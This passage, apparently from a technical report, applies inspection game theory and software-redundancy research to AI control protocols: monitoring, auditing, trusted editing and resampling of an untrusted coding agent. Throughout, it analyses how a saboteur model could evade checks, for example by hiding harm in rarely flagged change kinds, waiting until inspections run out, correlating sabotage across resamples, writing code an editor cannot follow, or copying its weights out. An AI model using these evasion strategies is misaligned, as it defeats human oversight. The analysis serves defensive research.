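| Contacts an outside address | 1% | 40% | 40 |
| Alters the logging | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Handles passwords | 8% | 24% | 3 |
| Anything else | 90% | 16% | 0.18 |

With a false-alarm limit of 2 percent, the best test flags the top two kinds and catches 60 percent of the sabotage. If the company instead flagged a quarter of the password changes, it would raise the same number of false alarms and catch 6 percent.

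The lemma assumes that both columns of percentages are known. This is fairly safe for the honest column, since the company can count its own ordinary changes. But the sabotage column describes only what the red team wrote for the test set, and a different red team can write something else. A model that puts all its sabotage into the last kind of change never sets off an alarm. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) separates inspection from quality control because a factory that tests for random defects faces no strategic adversary. A company that tunes its monitor on ordinary programming errors, or on last year's attacks, solves only the quality-control problem.

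If red chooses the column and can hide equally harmful sabotage in any of the four kinds, the company can do no better than flag 2 percent of each kind, since red will use whichever kind it flags least. The guaranteed detection rate is then 2 percent, the same as for alarms at random. Now suppose the sabotage only works if it contacts an outside address, alters the logging or handles passwords. These kinds make up 10 percent of honest work, so the company can flag a fifth of each within its budget and catch a fifth of the sabotage whatever red does. In general, the guaranteed detection rate is $\alpha$ divided by the share of honest work in kinds that can carry harm, up to a maximum of 1. Red's best reply is to copy the honest proportions among those kinds, which are one to one to eight in this example. The ratios for those kinds are then all equal, so the lemma gives no reason to flag one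 of them before another.

A monitor's guarantee therefore comes from actions that a saboteur cannot avoid and honest workers seldom take. The 60 percent figure depends on a particular mix of attacks, and the ROC curve does not show how much the figure would drop with a different mix.

### Inspecting nuclear material

Game theorists worked on this problem, mostly for arms control, decades before anyone applied it to AI models. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) starts from a statistical test and turns it into a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide what it has done. It surveys applications in arms control, insurance, accounting and environmental surveillance. One of the two models it solves is material accountancy, for which Avenhaus and Zamir (1994) give a full solution in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*.

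An inspector at a nuclear plant starts with the opening stock of material, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the closing stock. The difference is called the "material unaccounted for". If nobody has taken anything, measurement errors make it vary around zero in a bell curve. If the operator diverts material, the whole curve shifts to the right by the amount diverted. Each period, the inspector sees only this difference and decides whether to raise an alarm. Avenhaus and Zamir give the outcomes these payoffs, with the inspector's first.

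| | Operator behaves legally | Operator diverts material |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | $0,\;0$ | $-1,\;1$ |
| Alarm | $-e,\;-h$ | $-a,\;-b$ |

An undetected diversion is the worst outcome for the inspector, so $e$ and $a$ lie between 0 and 1. A false alarm hurts the operator less than getting caught, so $h$ is smaller than $b$. Because both sides dislike false alarms, the game is not zero-sum.

Avenhaus and Zamir solve it in two steps. They first fix the false-alarm rate and suppose that the operator has decided to divert a certain total. This leaves a zero-sum game over the detection rate, in which the inspector chooses a test and the operator chooses how to spread the diversion over the periods. This game does not depend on the payoffs in the table. If the errors follow a bell curve, the inspector's best test adds up the unaccounted material from all periods and raises an alarm if the total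 is too high. This test in effect ignores every stocktaking between the first and the last.

A small example shows why ignoring data helps. Suppose two periods have independent errors of equal size, the diversion is three times the standard deviation of one period's error, and the inspector accepts an overall false-alarm rate of 2 percent. Testing each period separately detects a diversion in a single period 75 percent of the time, but one split equally between the periods only 37 percent of the time, so the operator will split it. Testing the total detects either plan 53 percent of the time. An evaluation that tried only the single-period diversion would favour the separate tests.

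The other step is to choose the false-alarm rate. An operator who behaves legally expects $-h\alpha$. One who diverts gains 1 if the test misses it and loses $b$ otherwise, which averages $\beta-b(1-\beta)$. Setting the two equal gives

$$\beta=\frac{b-h\alpha}{1+b}.$$

This is a straight line on the graph of misses against false alarms, and the inspector picks the point where it crosses the curve for the best test. For the code monitor with its two bell curves and $h=0.1$, if the agent loses as much by getting caught as it gains by succeeding ($b=1$), the solution is a detection rate of 50 percent, with false alarms on about 1.1 percent of honest changes. If the agent loses three times as much, the detection rate falls to 25 percent and the false-alarm rate to 0.14 percent. If it loses a quarter as much, they rise to 81 percent and 7.4 percent. As $b$ approaches zero, the required detection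 rate approaches 100 percent, and the company ends up flagging everything. Deterrence can't set the threshold for an agent that doesn't mind getting caught, so the company has to set it by how many alarms it can handle.

Material accountancy also has an advantage over a code monitor. Matter is conserved, so diverting a given amount must raise the expected total by that amount, however the operator spreads the diversion. No similar law forces a sabotaged code change to raise its suspicion score. To get a similar guarantee, the company would have to find a trace that every working attack must leave, such as a connection to an outside address, and the guarantee would depend on whether any attack could work without leaving it.

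### Announcing the rule

If the inspector and the operator choose simultaneously, the operator diverts with some probability $q$ strictly between 0 and 1. It can't be zero, because an inspector who expected no diversions would never raise an alarm, and diversion would then be safe. The value of $q$ has to make the inspector content with the chosen false-alarm rate, which requires

$$\frac{e}{q}=e-(1-a)\,\beta'(\alpha),$$

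where $\beta'(\alpha)$ is the slope of the curve of misses at that point. For the code monitor with $b=1$, and with $e=0.1$ and $a=0.5$, this gives $q\approx 1.4$ percent.

If the inspector announces the test in advance and commits to it, the test and the operator's expected payoff stay the same, but in equilibrium the operator behaves legally. In the example, the inspector's expected loss falls from 0.011 to 0.001, and the remaining loss comes from false alarms. The operator is still indifferent between legal and illegal behaviour, so Avenhaus and Zamir recommend a slightly stricter test, which makes legal behaviour strictly better for the operator.

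Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, note that various international safeguards systems already tell the inspected party what the procedure is. They extend the result to inspections over many periods. As long as the payoffs don't depend on when an alarm comes, an equation of the same form sets the overall false-alarm rate. If the game has no fixed end and payoffs shrink with time, the inspector should instead look at average run lengths, the expected number of periods before an alarm. With the 2 percent threshold, an honest coding agent sets off an alarm about once in 50 changes, and an agent that sabotages everything sets one off within two changes on average. Comparing run lengths is useful against persistent, minor sabotage but helps little against an agent that attacks once, because the harm is already done when the run ends.

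### Spending a fixed number of inspections

Monitoring limits the number of false alarms, while auditing limits how many outputs can be read. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) studies an inspector with $m$ inspections to spread over $n$ periods. The other side sees each inspection as it happens. The inspector learns of a violation only by inspecting when it occurs, and the game then ends. The coding example is almost the same game, with $n=1{,}000$ and $m=20$.

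If getting caught ends the game but carries no further penalty, the best rule is to inspect with probability $m/n$, updating both numbers at each stage to what remains. This is the random inspection used in the coding example, so no other schedule would improve on its safety value of 0.02. The rule is best however many violations the other side intends, so an inspector can use it without knowing whether the agent plans one sabotaged change or hundreds.

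The number of violations does affect the damage. An agent that sabotages every change until inspectors catch it gets through

$$\frac{n-m}{m+1}=\frac{980}{21}\approx 47$$

changes on average. The 20 inspections cut the 980 uninspected changes into 21 stretches of equal average length, and the agent gets the first stretch. Without the shutdown it would get all 980. For harms that are individually small, ending the game at the first discovery is worth far more than the 2 percent inspection rate suggests.

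A penalty makes the agent wait longer before violating. In von Stengel's version with an announced rule, the agent acts legally as long as any inspections remain and then violates in every remaining period, so its violations come at the end instead of the start. The inspector responds by saving inspections for later. With one inspection, ten periods and a penalty equal to the gain, the best rule inspects each of the first nine periods with probability $1/11$ and the last with probability $2/11$. An agent that violates in the first period succeeds with probability $10/11$ and is penalized with probability $1/11$, so its expected payoff is $9/11$. An agent that waits until the last period violates only if the inspection has already been used, which also gives $9/11$. If every period were equally likely to be inspected, the agent would do better by waiting.

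A company can avoid part of this problem by hiding from the agent which changes people have read, so that the agent cannot count the inspections and wait until none are left.

### Choosing targets and punishments together

Not all changes are equally dangerous, and an auditor may be able to choose the punishment as well as the targets, as in the hospital model of Blocki and colleagues. The auditor can inspect one of $n$ targets and chooses probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ that add up to 1. The auditor also chooses a punishment $x$ between 0 and 1, which costs the auditor $\kappa x$ whether or not anyone incurs it (a hospital that threatens its staff with heavy fines, for example, may find that they work less well). Write $U_D$ for the auditor's payoff and $U_A$ for the adversary's, with a superscript $a$ if the auditor inspects the attacked target and $u$ if not. Conitzer and Sandholm's method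 then gives one problem for each target $t_*$ that the adversary might attack:

$$\max_{p,\,x}\;\; p_*U_D^a(t_*)+(1-p_*)U_D^u(t_*)-\kappa x$$

subject to the condition, for every other target $t_i$,

$$p_i\big(U_A^a(t_i)-x\big)+(1-p_i)U_A^u(t_i)\;\le\; p_*\big(U_A^a(t_*)-x\big)+(1-p_*)U_A^u(t_*).$$

The condition makes $t_*$ the adversary's best response, and the auditor uses the best of the $n$ solutions.

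For a fixed punishment, each of these problems is a linear program. Choosing the punishment as well makes them harder because of the products $p_ix$ and $p_*x$. If an auditor always inspects a target and imposes a punishment of 0.1, the attacker there faces an expected punishment of 0.1. The same is true if the auditor inspects a tenth of the time and imposes a punishment of 1. The policy halfway between these, with 0.55 for both, gives an expected punishment of about 0.30. Two policies can thus satisfy the condition on $t_*$ while a policy between them violates it, and standard fast optimisation methods rely on this never happening.

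A search that raises the punishment only while results improve can also miss the best level. Suppose there are two equally valuable targets, and a successful attack gains the adversary 1 and loses the auditor 1. Not attacking gives the adversary 0. The auditor inspects each target half the time, so with punishment $x$ an attack is worth $0.5-0.5x$ to the adversary. Every punishment below 1 leaves the attack profitable, and the auditor loses $0.5+\kappa x$, which gets worse as $x$ rises. At $x=1$ the adversary has no reason to attack, and the auditor's loss drops to $\kappa$. A search starting at zero would therefore stop at once, even when $\kappa$ is tiny and full punishment is clearly best.

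Blocki and colleagues avoid this difficulty by showing that at the best solution, each of the other targets either gets no inspections or is exactly as attractive as $t_*$. This leaves a short list of cases, which can be solved by finding the roots of a polynomial. The computing time for each $t_*$ grows at worst with about the fifth power of the number of targets. This is practical for ten classes of code change but not for 1,000 separate changes, so a company would have to group its changes first and accept that the agent may know which changes in a group are the most dangerous.

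### What would punish a model

A hospital can fine an employee, but to punish an AI model, the company would need a penalty that it can impose and that works against the model's goals.

Withdrawing the model is the obvious candidate for a penalty. It is closest to von Stengel's case without a further penalty, where discovery only ends the game. Withdrawal removes future opportunities, which matters for a model whose goal is to cause many small harms or to keep operating for its own reasons. A model whose goal is to cause one large harm loses nothing if it is withdrawn after succeeding, and if it fails, it is no worse off than if it had never tried.

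Retraining might deter a model that cares whether its present goals survive. It could also reduce the danger directly by changing those goals, in which case it isn't really a punishment. But the company can only retrain on the sabotage it has found. With the four kinds of change above, training against the discovered cases would discourage suspicious connections and altered logs, but might not affect the sabotage that never set off an alarm.

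A reliable monitor makes any such threat more effective. With random inspection of 2 percent of outputs, the agent's loss from getting caught had to exceed 49 times its gain from success. With a detection rate of 60 percent, the loss has to exceed only two thirds of the gain, provided the agent can't find an attack that the monitor catches less often.

The company must also be willing to carry out the threat. Withdrawing a capable model is expensive, and a company may be embarrassed to admit that its model was sabotaging the work. Avenhaus and Zamir examined a similar reluctance in a two-period game without commitment. Their parameter $a$ measures the inspector's loss when an alarm reveals a real diversion, on a scale where an undetected diversion is a loss of 1. When they raised $a$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in one series of calculations, the probability of diversion rose from 6 to 82 percent, because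 the operator exploits the inspector's reluctance to discover a diversion.

Developers don't know what an untrusted model wants, so they can't work out how large a punishment would deter it. Only prevention works against a model that values a single success more than anything the company can take away, or that could use a success to escape the company's reach, for instance by copying its own weights to an outside computer. The safety value already assumes this kind of opponent. Deterrence may make a protocol safer in practice than its safety value indicates, but a company that relied on it would be guessing at the model's goals.

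### Fixed and adaptive audits

An auditor can also choose whether to set inspection rates in advance or adjust them to the reports received. Das and colleagues analyse this choice for applicants for benefits or credit, who may misreport their circumstances. Each applicant belongs to one of $m$ types and reports a type, and higher reports receive higher payments. The auditor sets an inspection probability for each report. Das and colleagues again assume the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor, and their algorithm finds probabilities that bring the auditor's guarantee as close as desired to the best achievable.

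Assuming that applicants break ties honestly can lead an auditor to choose a much worse inspection rate. In one example, where the critical rate is one quarter, the auditor gets 0.25 at exactly that rate and nearly 1.875 just above it. An auditor who made this assumption would choose exactly one quarter and overestimate the result more than sevenfold.

An adaptive auditor sees the overall distribution of reports before deciding how often to inspect each kind, so it can respond to a sudden rush of high claims, which suggests fraud. Das and colleagues prove that adapting gains the auditor at most an arbitrarily small margin over the best fixed rates, under two main conditions. There must be so many applicants that no single one affects the distribution of reports, and penalties must not rise proportionally faster than payments. A penalty equal to the payment plus a fixed sum, for example, meets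 the second condition.

The proof uses the fact that an applicant's incentive to lie depends only on the inspection rates that actually apply. Any equilibrium under an adaptive rule is therefore also an equilibrium under some fixed rates. An adaptive rule can only select among equilibria, for example by threatening to inspect everyone if the reports look wrong. Under the condition on penalties, fixed rates can already get as close as desired to the best equilibrium, so this selection gives no advantage.

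This result and its reasoning don't carry over easily to an untrusted model. One model writes all 1,000 changes, so it controls the distribution an adaptive company would watch. It could draw the inspectors to a burst of odd but honest password changes and put the sabotage elsewhere. Parallel copies of the model may not count as many small applicants either, because they are likely to act alike. The result also applies when the auditor pays for each inspection and can buy as many as needed. With a fixed budget, Das and colleagues analyze only adaptive audits, and they leave open what happens with a finite number of agents or with inspectors who make mistakes. A company with 20 inspections and one agent therefore can't conclude from this work that adjusting its inspection rates is either pointless or safe.

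### Before the harm or after it

So far the inspector has read a change before it took effect, but many real audits happen afterwards. When a hospital reviews who opened a patient's file, the employee has already seen it. The review can still limit the damage, identify the culprit and discourage others. In Blocki and colleagues' model of such audits, a government agency or a journalist eventually exposes any attack the auditor misses, and that attack does the organisation more harm than one the auditor catches.

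When harm is irreversible, the timing of an inspection can matter more than its thoroughness. Suppose the company accepts a sabotaged backup script at noon, and the script runs at midnight and sends the customer records to an outside address. Reading 20 of 1,000 changes at six in the evening gives a safety value of 0.02, while reading all 1,000 the next morning gives a safety value of zero. The inspection must come before the harm but can come after acceptance, so the company can use any gap between the two to inspect without delaying honest work.

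Nuclear inspectors have a similar deadline. Avenhaus and Krieger quote the international treaty system's aim of deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection", and they classify inspection games partly by how the models treat time. Some models measure how long a violation goes undetected, while others consider only whether it is detected before a critical moment. The second kind fits the backup script better. The first kind fits minor errors introduced gradually into a code base, where an audit after the fact retains much of its value.

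Waiting gives an inspector more information. When timing doesn't matter, Avenhaus and Zamir find that the inspector should raise no alarm until the last period and then judge the total. When early detection has value, the inspector does raise alarms in the first period, and the operator may abandon a half-finished diversion if the first reading looks too suspicious. A company faces the same trade-off when an AI splits sabotage between two changes. An inspector who waits can read both halves together, but waiting prevents the harm only if the company keeps the second half from running in the meantime.

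### Letting the monitor direct the inspectors

In practice a company would use the monitor to decide what people read, and keep a few inspections for changes chosen at random. Take the 2 percent threshold, with about 20 alarms and 980 unflagged changes. Let inspectors read a share $q_F$ of the flagged changes and $q_U$ of the others, so that the budget requires $20q_F+980q_U=20$. If the agent's sabotage sets off an alarm with probability $s$, inspectors catch it with probability

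$$s\,q_F+(1-s)\,q_U.$$

Inspecting one more alarm adds $s/20$ to this, and inspecting one more unflagged change adds $(1-s)/980$. The two are equal at $s=0.02$, which is the false-alarm rate. Inspecting an alarm is therefore more useful whenever sabotage sets off alarms more often than honest work does. The company doesn't know the relevant $s$, which is the one for the best-disguised sabotage the agent can write.

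| Inspections | Caught if $s=0.6$ | Caught if $s=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 on alarms | 60% | 0% |
| 15 on alarms, 5 on unflagged changes | 45% | 0.5% |
| 20 at random over all changes | 2% | 2% |

The five random checks raise the chance of catching the next attack by half a percentage point if the agent can evade the monitor, but lower it by 15 points if the monitor's detection rate is 60 percent. A company that wanted only to catch the next attack would therefore need to think evasion about 30 times as likely as a 60 percent detection rate to justify the checks.

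The better reason for random checks is that inspectors who read only flagged changes can never discover what the monitor misses. Their records would look the same whether the unflagged changes were all honest or full of sabotage. But random checks find these misses slowly. If an agent sabotages 1 percent of its changes and always evades the monitor, five checks per 1,000 changes find the first case after about 20,000 changes on average. By then about 200 sabotaged changes have gone live. This may be tolerable if the harms are small and repairable. Once the company finds the first case, it can correct the monitor and search its old records.

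The company can speed this up by not checking changes that cannot do harm. In simulations by Das and colleagues with three types of applicant, the best policies never inspected the lowest claim, since nobody gains by falsely making it. If 400 of the unflagged changes only correct the wording of a manual that no program reads, the company can use its five checks on the other 580, which raises the share checked from 0.5 to 0.9 percent. But the agent then has a reason to find out whether any program reads the manual, since changes to it are no longer checked.

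## Trusted editing and resampling: changing or repeating the work

A company that doubts a change can have the trusted model rewrite it, or ask the untrusted model to do the task again and compare the results, instead of rejecting the change or finding someone to read it. Rewriting helps only if the trusted model understands the change, and comparing versions doesn't help if the second repeats the fault in the first.

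### The editor as a noisy channel

A trusted editor acts on code like a *noisy channel* in information theory, which takes in a message and passes on a version that may contain errors. It has two error rates. Let $\sigma$ be the chance that the harm in a sabotaged change survives the edit, and $\lambda$ the chance that an honest change loses its useful work. If the company edits every change and the agent sabotages one, the usefulness is $1-\lambda$ and the safety value is $1-\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the rate for the sabotage most likely to survive.

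Suppose a change is harmful with probability $p$. Count the work in an honest change as 1, let harm cost $H$ times as much, and assume that a sabotaged change contains no useful work. Rejecting the change is then worth 0, accepting it unedited is worth $(1-p)-pH$, and editing it is worth $(1-\lambda)(1-p)-\sigma pH$. Editing is the best of the three when the odds of harm satisfy

$$\frac{\lambda}{(1-\sigma)H}\;<\;\frac{p}{1-p}\;<\;\frac{1-\lambda}{\sigma H}.$$

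Below the lower limit the company should accept the change as it is, and above the upper limit it should reject it. There is a gap between the limits only if $\sigma+\lambda<1$. An editor whose two rates add up to 1 does no better than rejecting changes at random. For example, a company that rejects 30 percent of changes at random loses 30 percent of the honest work and lets through 70 percent of the harm.

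Suppose an editor has $\sigma=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, and the monitor flags 2 percent of honest changes and 60 percent of sabotaged ones. If one change in 1,000 is harmful, the odds of harm are about 0.03 for a flagged change and 0.0004 for an unflagged one.

| | Harm costs 100 honest changes | Harm costs 1,000 honest changes |
|---|---|---|
| Odds at which editing is best | 0.0022 to 0.08 | 0.00022 to 0.008 |
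| Flagged changes | Edit | Reject |
| Unflagged changes | Accept | Edit |

When the stakes rise tenfold, the editor should edit the unflagged changes instead of the flagged ones, because flagged changes become too dangerous to use even after an edit and unflagged ones are no longer safe enough to use unedited.

This calculation needs a value for $p$, but nobody knows how often an untrusted model will attempt sabotage. The safety value doesn't need $p$ because it assumes the model attempts sabotage. If the agent's best sabotage sets off an alarm 60 percent of the time, and a tenth of the flagged sabotage survives editing, then editing flagged changes instead of rejecting them lowers the safety value from 0.60 to 0.54 and raises usefulness from 0.98 to 0.996. Few companies would make that trade. But if the agent can write sabotage that never sets off an alarm, rejecting flagged changes doesn't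 stop it, and the company may as well edit them and keep most of the honest work.

### What a weaker editor loses

Suppose the editor understands any given part of a change with probability $a$, which falls as the gap in ability between the two models widens. It keeps the useful parts that it understands and deletes the harmful ones. When it doesn't understand a part, it keeps it with probability $k$. Then

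$$\sigma=(1-a)\,k,\qquad \lambda=(1-a)(1-k).$$

The two rates add up to $1-a$, so telling the editor to be more or less cautious can only lower one by raising the other. A wider gap raises both. With $k=\tfrac12$, each rises from 5 to 20 percent when $a$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

These formulas overstate how well the editor works because they treat harmful code as no more obscure than honest code. An agent that can write code the editor doesn't understand will put the harm there, and then $\sigma=k$ however good the editor is on average. The company can reduce $\sigma$ to zero by having the editor delete everything it doesn't understand, but then $\lambda=1-a$, which is large for long changes. If a change has ten parts and needs all of them, an editor that understands each part with probability 0.9 preserves only 35 percent of honest changes, while one that understands each part with probability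 0.99 preserves 90 percent.

The editor may also misunderstand something without detecting the mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They had models grade one another on multiple-choice questions, using the grader's own answers as the key. Graders underrated models more accurate than themselves because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong. They overrated less accurate models because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake.

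The first effect has a simple lower bound. If the trusted model is right on 70 percent of questions and the untrusted model on 90 percent, then on at least 20 percent of all questions the untrusted model is right and the trusted model is wrong. The grader therefore rejects at least 22 percent of the untrusted model's correct answers. If the trusted model's accuracy were 45 percent, the grader would reject at least half of them. An editor that replaced every answer it disagreed with would give the company the trusted model's answers, which the company could have had without the untrusted model.

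Editing is probably easier than this kind of grading, since the editor sees the untrusted model's work and can check a solution it could not have found itself. How much easier depends on the task. An editor can often quickly verify that a script makes a correct backup, but verifying that the script does nothing else takes much longer.

### Two versions that fail together

Resampling is a form of redundancy, which engineers have long used to make hardware reliable. The software equivalent is *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If versions failed independently, two that each failed on 1 percent of inputs would both fail on 0.01 percent.

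Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is usually too optimistic. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$. For that input, two separately produced versions both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}]=\mathbb{E}\big[\theta(x)^2\big]=\mu^2+\operatorname{Var}\big(\theta(x)\big),$$

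where $\mu$ is the mean failure rate. If every input has a failure rate of 1 percent, the variance is zero and joint failures occur on 0.01 percent of inputs. If instead a tenth of the inputs have a failure rate of 10 percent and the rest never cause a failure, the mean is still 1 percent, but both versions fail on $0.1\times 0.1^2$, or 0.1 percent, which is ten times as many. The programmers in this example never spoke to one another. They only found the same inputs hard.

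Two particular versions may fail on entirely different inputs, but the formula averages over all pairs the same process could have produced. This average is never below the independent figure, because a variance can't be negative.

The difference matters more as the number of versions grows. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails on two inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, it takes seventeen versions. Adding versions can even raise the failure rate. On an input where 60 percent of versions fail, a majority vote fails 65 percent of the time with three versions and 68 percent with five.

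### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested the assumption. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately but followed the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

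Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures with 99 percent confidence.

Students with different backgrounds still made the same mistakes. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault affected programs from both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounding. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student left out the second case. The same mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the surrounding code differed.

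Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had acknowledged in their conclusion that the result might not extend to other programs, and that using several versions could still be worthwhile if engineers allowed for joint failures when predicting reliability. Such allowances are hard to check for the most demanding uses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

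Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. On a million inputs, these programs had 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, which every agent had read.

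Redundancy still helped a great deal. A single version failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. For ordinary mistakes, a blue team can therefore get a worthwhile gain from versions that are far from independent, so independence is the wrong test for deciding whether to resample.

### Shared mistakes in language models

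The agents in that experiment ran on different models, whereas a protocol that resamples usually asks one model several times. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared the two cases on 224 programming problems with twelve models. They measured the gain from a majority vote as a share of the gain expected if the versions of a program failed independently. The share was 43 percent for groups of three versions and 44 percent for groups of five. When all the versions came from the same model, it fell below 30 percent.

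Estimation problems fit the pattern behind Eckhardt and Lee's formula almost exactly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated each model's average error on a question from the scatter of individual answers around it. The scatter was almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.01 and 0.03, so averaging more answers removes it. But two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. Switching to a second model therefore removes little of the error that remains after averaging.

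Models also tend to make the same mistake, which matters for any protocol that treats agreement as a good sign. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84 percent, below the best single model's 91 percent, although at least one model was right on 98 percent of the questions.

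Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer, but also between accurate models from any developer. A blue team therefore faces a tradeoff, because a stronger trusted model is a better editor but is also more likely to share the untrusted model's blind spots.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity can disappoint. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then both accept the same false claim with probability

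$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Lower correlation reduces only the second term, and a more diverse partner may have a higher error rate, which raises the first. In one of their comparisons, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the models' judgements, that rate rose slightly.

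For larger groups, a common summary is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information. With $n$ judges and an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1 percent of the set. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

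*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the average correlation between models' failures does not determine how often they all fail at once. Suppose three models each fail on half the questions. If the number of failures per question is always odd, and the four possible patterns are equally likely, any two models fail independently, yet all three fail together a quarter of the time. If the number is always even, with the four possible patterns again equally likely, any two still fail independently, but all three never fail together. Among 67 real models, Chen found that all were wrong on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 percent. The measured figure rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that a blue team should count joint failures directly instead of inferring them from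 pairs.

### Correlation as a move for the red team

All of these measurements concern honest mistakes. A programmer who confuses angles with cosines isn't trying to fail on the same inputs as anyone else, so the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula depends on the task and the people, and testers can estimate it. If the untrusted model is hostile, $\theta(x)$ is the probability that it sabotages task $x$, and the red team chooses that probability.

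Suppose the agent wants to sabotage 1 percent of its tasks. If it sabotages each sample independently with probability 1 percent, two samples of the same task are both bad only 0.01 percent of the time, so comparing them reveals almost every attempt. If it instead chooses 1 percent of the tasks and sabotages those every time, the average sabotage rate is still 1 percent, but both samples are bad on 1 percent of tasks, the highest rate that average allows. The samples don't need to communicate to do this, because each sees the same request and can apply the same rule to it.

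A laboratory that measured $\theta(x)$ on honest errors and used the result in the formula would therefore be treating $\theta$ as fixed, when Red chooses it in the game. If a protocol accepts a change only when all $n$ samples agree, sabotage of a given task gets through with probability $\theta^n$, provided the bad samples also match. Red's best response is to make $\theta$ as large as it can. If nothing prevents $\theta$ from reaching 1, comparing samples adds no safety, however many samples the company buys.

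A real model may not be able to behave so consistently. If it can produce matching sabotage at most 90 percent of the time, the sabotage gets through five samples 59 percent of the time and ten samples 35 percent. The protocol also makes honest work less useful. If an honest sample differs from the standard solution 2 percent of the time, five samples all agree on about 90 percent of tasks, so a company that rejects the rest has a usefulness of 0.90. To give resampling a safety value above zero, someone has to show a limit on how consistent the untrusted model can be, and its ordinary error rate doesn't provide that limit.

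The blue team can get the second version from the trusted model, so that red doesn't control it. The two versions then share a harmful flaw only if the trusted model happens to make a matching mistake. Gorbett and colleagues calculate that if one model has an error rate of 10 percent and the other 5 percent, the rate of shared errors can range from 0.5 percent, if the errors are independent, to 5 percent, if one model's errors all fall within the other's. An honest pair will be somewhere in that range, but a hostile model that can predict the trusted model's mistakes has a reason to aim for the top of it, where the second version exposes none of its flaws.

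A company can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking both models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept "61 is larger than 72" and also accept "61 is smaller than 72", they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues use the rate of such contradictions as a guaranteed minimum for shared error. But a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one never contradicts itself, so this minimum can be zero while the real rate is high. Careless models contradict themselves more often than deceptive ones would.

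### A precedent from volunteer computing

Volunteer computing projects such as SETI@home divide a huge calculation among strangers' computers, and some of these strangers may deliberately send back false results. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* compares defences against them within one model, much like comparing control protocols within one game.

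In this model, a fraction $f$ of the workers are saboteurs, and each saboteur falsifies a result with probability $s$. The model scores each defence on its error rate, which is the share of accepted results that are false, and its slowdown, which is how much longer the calculation takes than with no defence. Under *voting*, the project repeats each task until $m$ results match. Under *spot-checking*, it gives workers some tasks whose answers it can verify, at a rate $q$. If a worker fails a check, the project bans that worker and redoes all of the worker's earlier tasks.

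A saboteur that falsifies a share $s$ of its $n$ tasks escapes every spot check with probability $(1-qs)^n$. False results survive only if it escapes, so the surviving share is $s(1-qs)^n$. This is largest when $s$ is about $1/(qn)$, where it comes to roughly $1/(qne)$, with $e\approx 2.72$. Cheating more often gets the saboteur caught, and cheating less often does less damage. Over all workers, Sarmenta's bound on the error rate is

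$$\frac{1}{qne}\cdot\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

With 50 tasks per worker, a tenth of them spot checks, and $m=2$ for voting, the model gives these results:

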